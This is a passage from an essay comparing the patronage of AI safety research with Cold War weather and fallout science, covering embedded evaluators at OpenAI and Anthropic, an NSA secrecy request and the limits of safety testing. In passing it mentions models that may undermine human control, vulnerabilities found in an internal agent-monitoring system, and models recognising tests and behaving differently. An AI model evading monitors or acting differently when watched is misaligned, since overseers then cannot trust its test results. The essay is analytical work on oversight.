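| Group | What it is assessing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within that run |
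| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication and remove confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redaction of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge. Apollo may publish what an employee tells the evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

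Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal. Critics think the limits are too tight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

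In all these arrangements, the company and the evaluator share control over the questions, roughly as military patrons and professors did. OpenAI agreed to have one training run examined, and METR decides what to look for in it. Goodfire's position is the most ambiguous because its main readers work for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

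### A security agency asks for silence

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics of codes. The NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

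This request concerned research the NSA had apparently not paid for, so it is a different kind of influence from a research contract. It bears on safety because finding such weaknesses before criminals do helps keep AI from causing harm. The NSA has a real reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it would help attackers. But its jobs of protecting American communications and intercepting foreign ones can conflict, because a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for interception.

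The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. What happened to the Air Force's secret report on hail supports her. Publishing a flaw in a widely used code is far more dangerous than publishing a way to recognize hail, so some delay is easier to defend. But the NSA's request would have stopped some of the work rather than only delayed its publication.

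### Point by point

| | Weather forecasting | Fallout research | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main patrons | Armed services and Weather Bureau | AEC and Defense Department | AI companies, foundations and governments |
| Publication | Mostly open | Important data secret | Many open papers; company evidence often redacted |
| What researchers had to borrow | Computers | Sampling aircraft and bomb data | Unreleased models and internal records |
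| Patron gains from a reassuring answer? | No | Yes | Companies do |
| How soon can outsiders check a result? | The next day | After years | Quickly for some claims, perhaps never for others |

The number of patrons seems to be an advantage for AI safety researchers mainly when they don't need access to unreleased models. A researcher whom one company turns down can apply to a foundation, a government or a rival company. In 1950 a meteorologist could choose among several military services, but they all belonged to one government preparing for one war. Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, however, so METR can refuse a company's money and still need its permission to do its work.

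Yang names access to computers, institutions and talent as three factors that shaped national forecasting programs. Weather groups could eventually get their own computers, and Lynch could repeat the Princeton group's forecasts decades later because the group had published its method. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment without the records that Anthropic redacted.

Even a released model can be hard to test independently. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. The experiments needed equipment and skills that are rare outside the big AI companies, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders, including METR, to review the methods. The reviewers' comments changed the experiments, and OpenAI gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

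Newcomers to AI safety often learn the subject through short fellowships. Anthropic, for example, pays fellows to spend several months on safety projects with its researchers as mentors. The program trains far fewer people than the Army's courses for weather officers did, but it may connect them more closely to the patron. Most weather officers left the service when the war ended, while a successful fellow may well hope for a job at the company.

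The largest difference between weather forecasting and AI safety is how easily anyone can check the results. The next day's weather exposed a bad forecast. Some safety claims are almost as easy to check. An outsider can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests. But a company may also claim that its model will almost never do something disastrous, and the test for that is much weaker. If a model behaves well in every one of a series of independent tests, then, with 95 percent confidence:

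highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Even this assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' ability to recognize a test among the reasons for giving outsiders deeper access. Meteorologists did not have this problem, because checking a forecast does not change the weather.

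Claims about fallout were also hard to check until the debris came down in rain and anyone with the right equipment could measure it. AI safety has some equivalents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which affected people outside the company responsible, but that sort of evidence appears only once harm has occurred.

### The cases for and against company funding

The best case for company funding is that much of the important work can only happen inside a company. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause trouble while only the company's own staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures. Researchers inside the company can see all this as it happens and get problems fixed. They work on current models,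 while a university group may have to study an older or smaller one. The companies also have expertise that few others can match, and a practical reason to want real answers, since an unreliable model will hurt their own staff and customers first.

Company access has also produced findings that the companies probably did not want. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in October 2026. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which suggests that the company did not control METR's conclusions.

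The best argument against company funding is that the company can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's conclusions, which addresses part of the objection but not the point about dismissal.

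The stakes for the companies are also growing. Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public, so an alarming report could be very expensive. If an evaluator published one, the company could then narrow the scope of their next agreement without censoring anything. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because the next report would not mention the questions the evaluator no longer asks.

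Lester Machta, who contradicted the AEC over strontium-90, was better protected because he worked for another agency and Congress could demand documents. METR's $71 million from donors gives it somewhat similar independence, but its access to information depends on what each AI company has agreed to show it.
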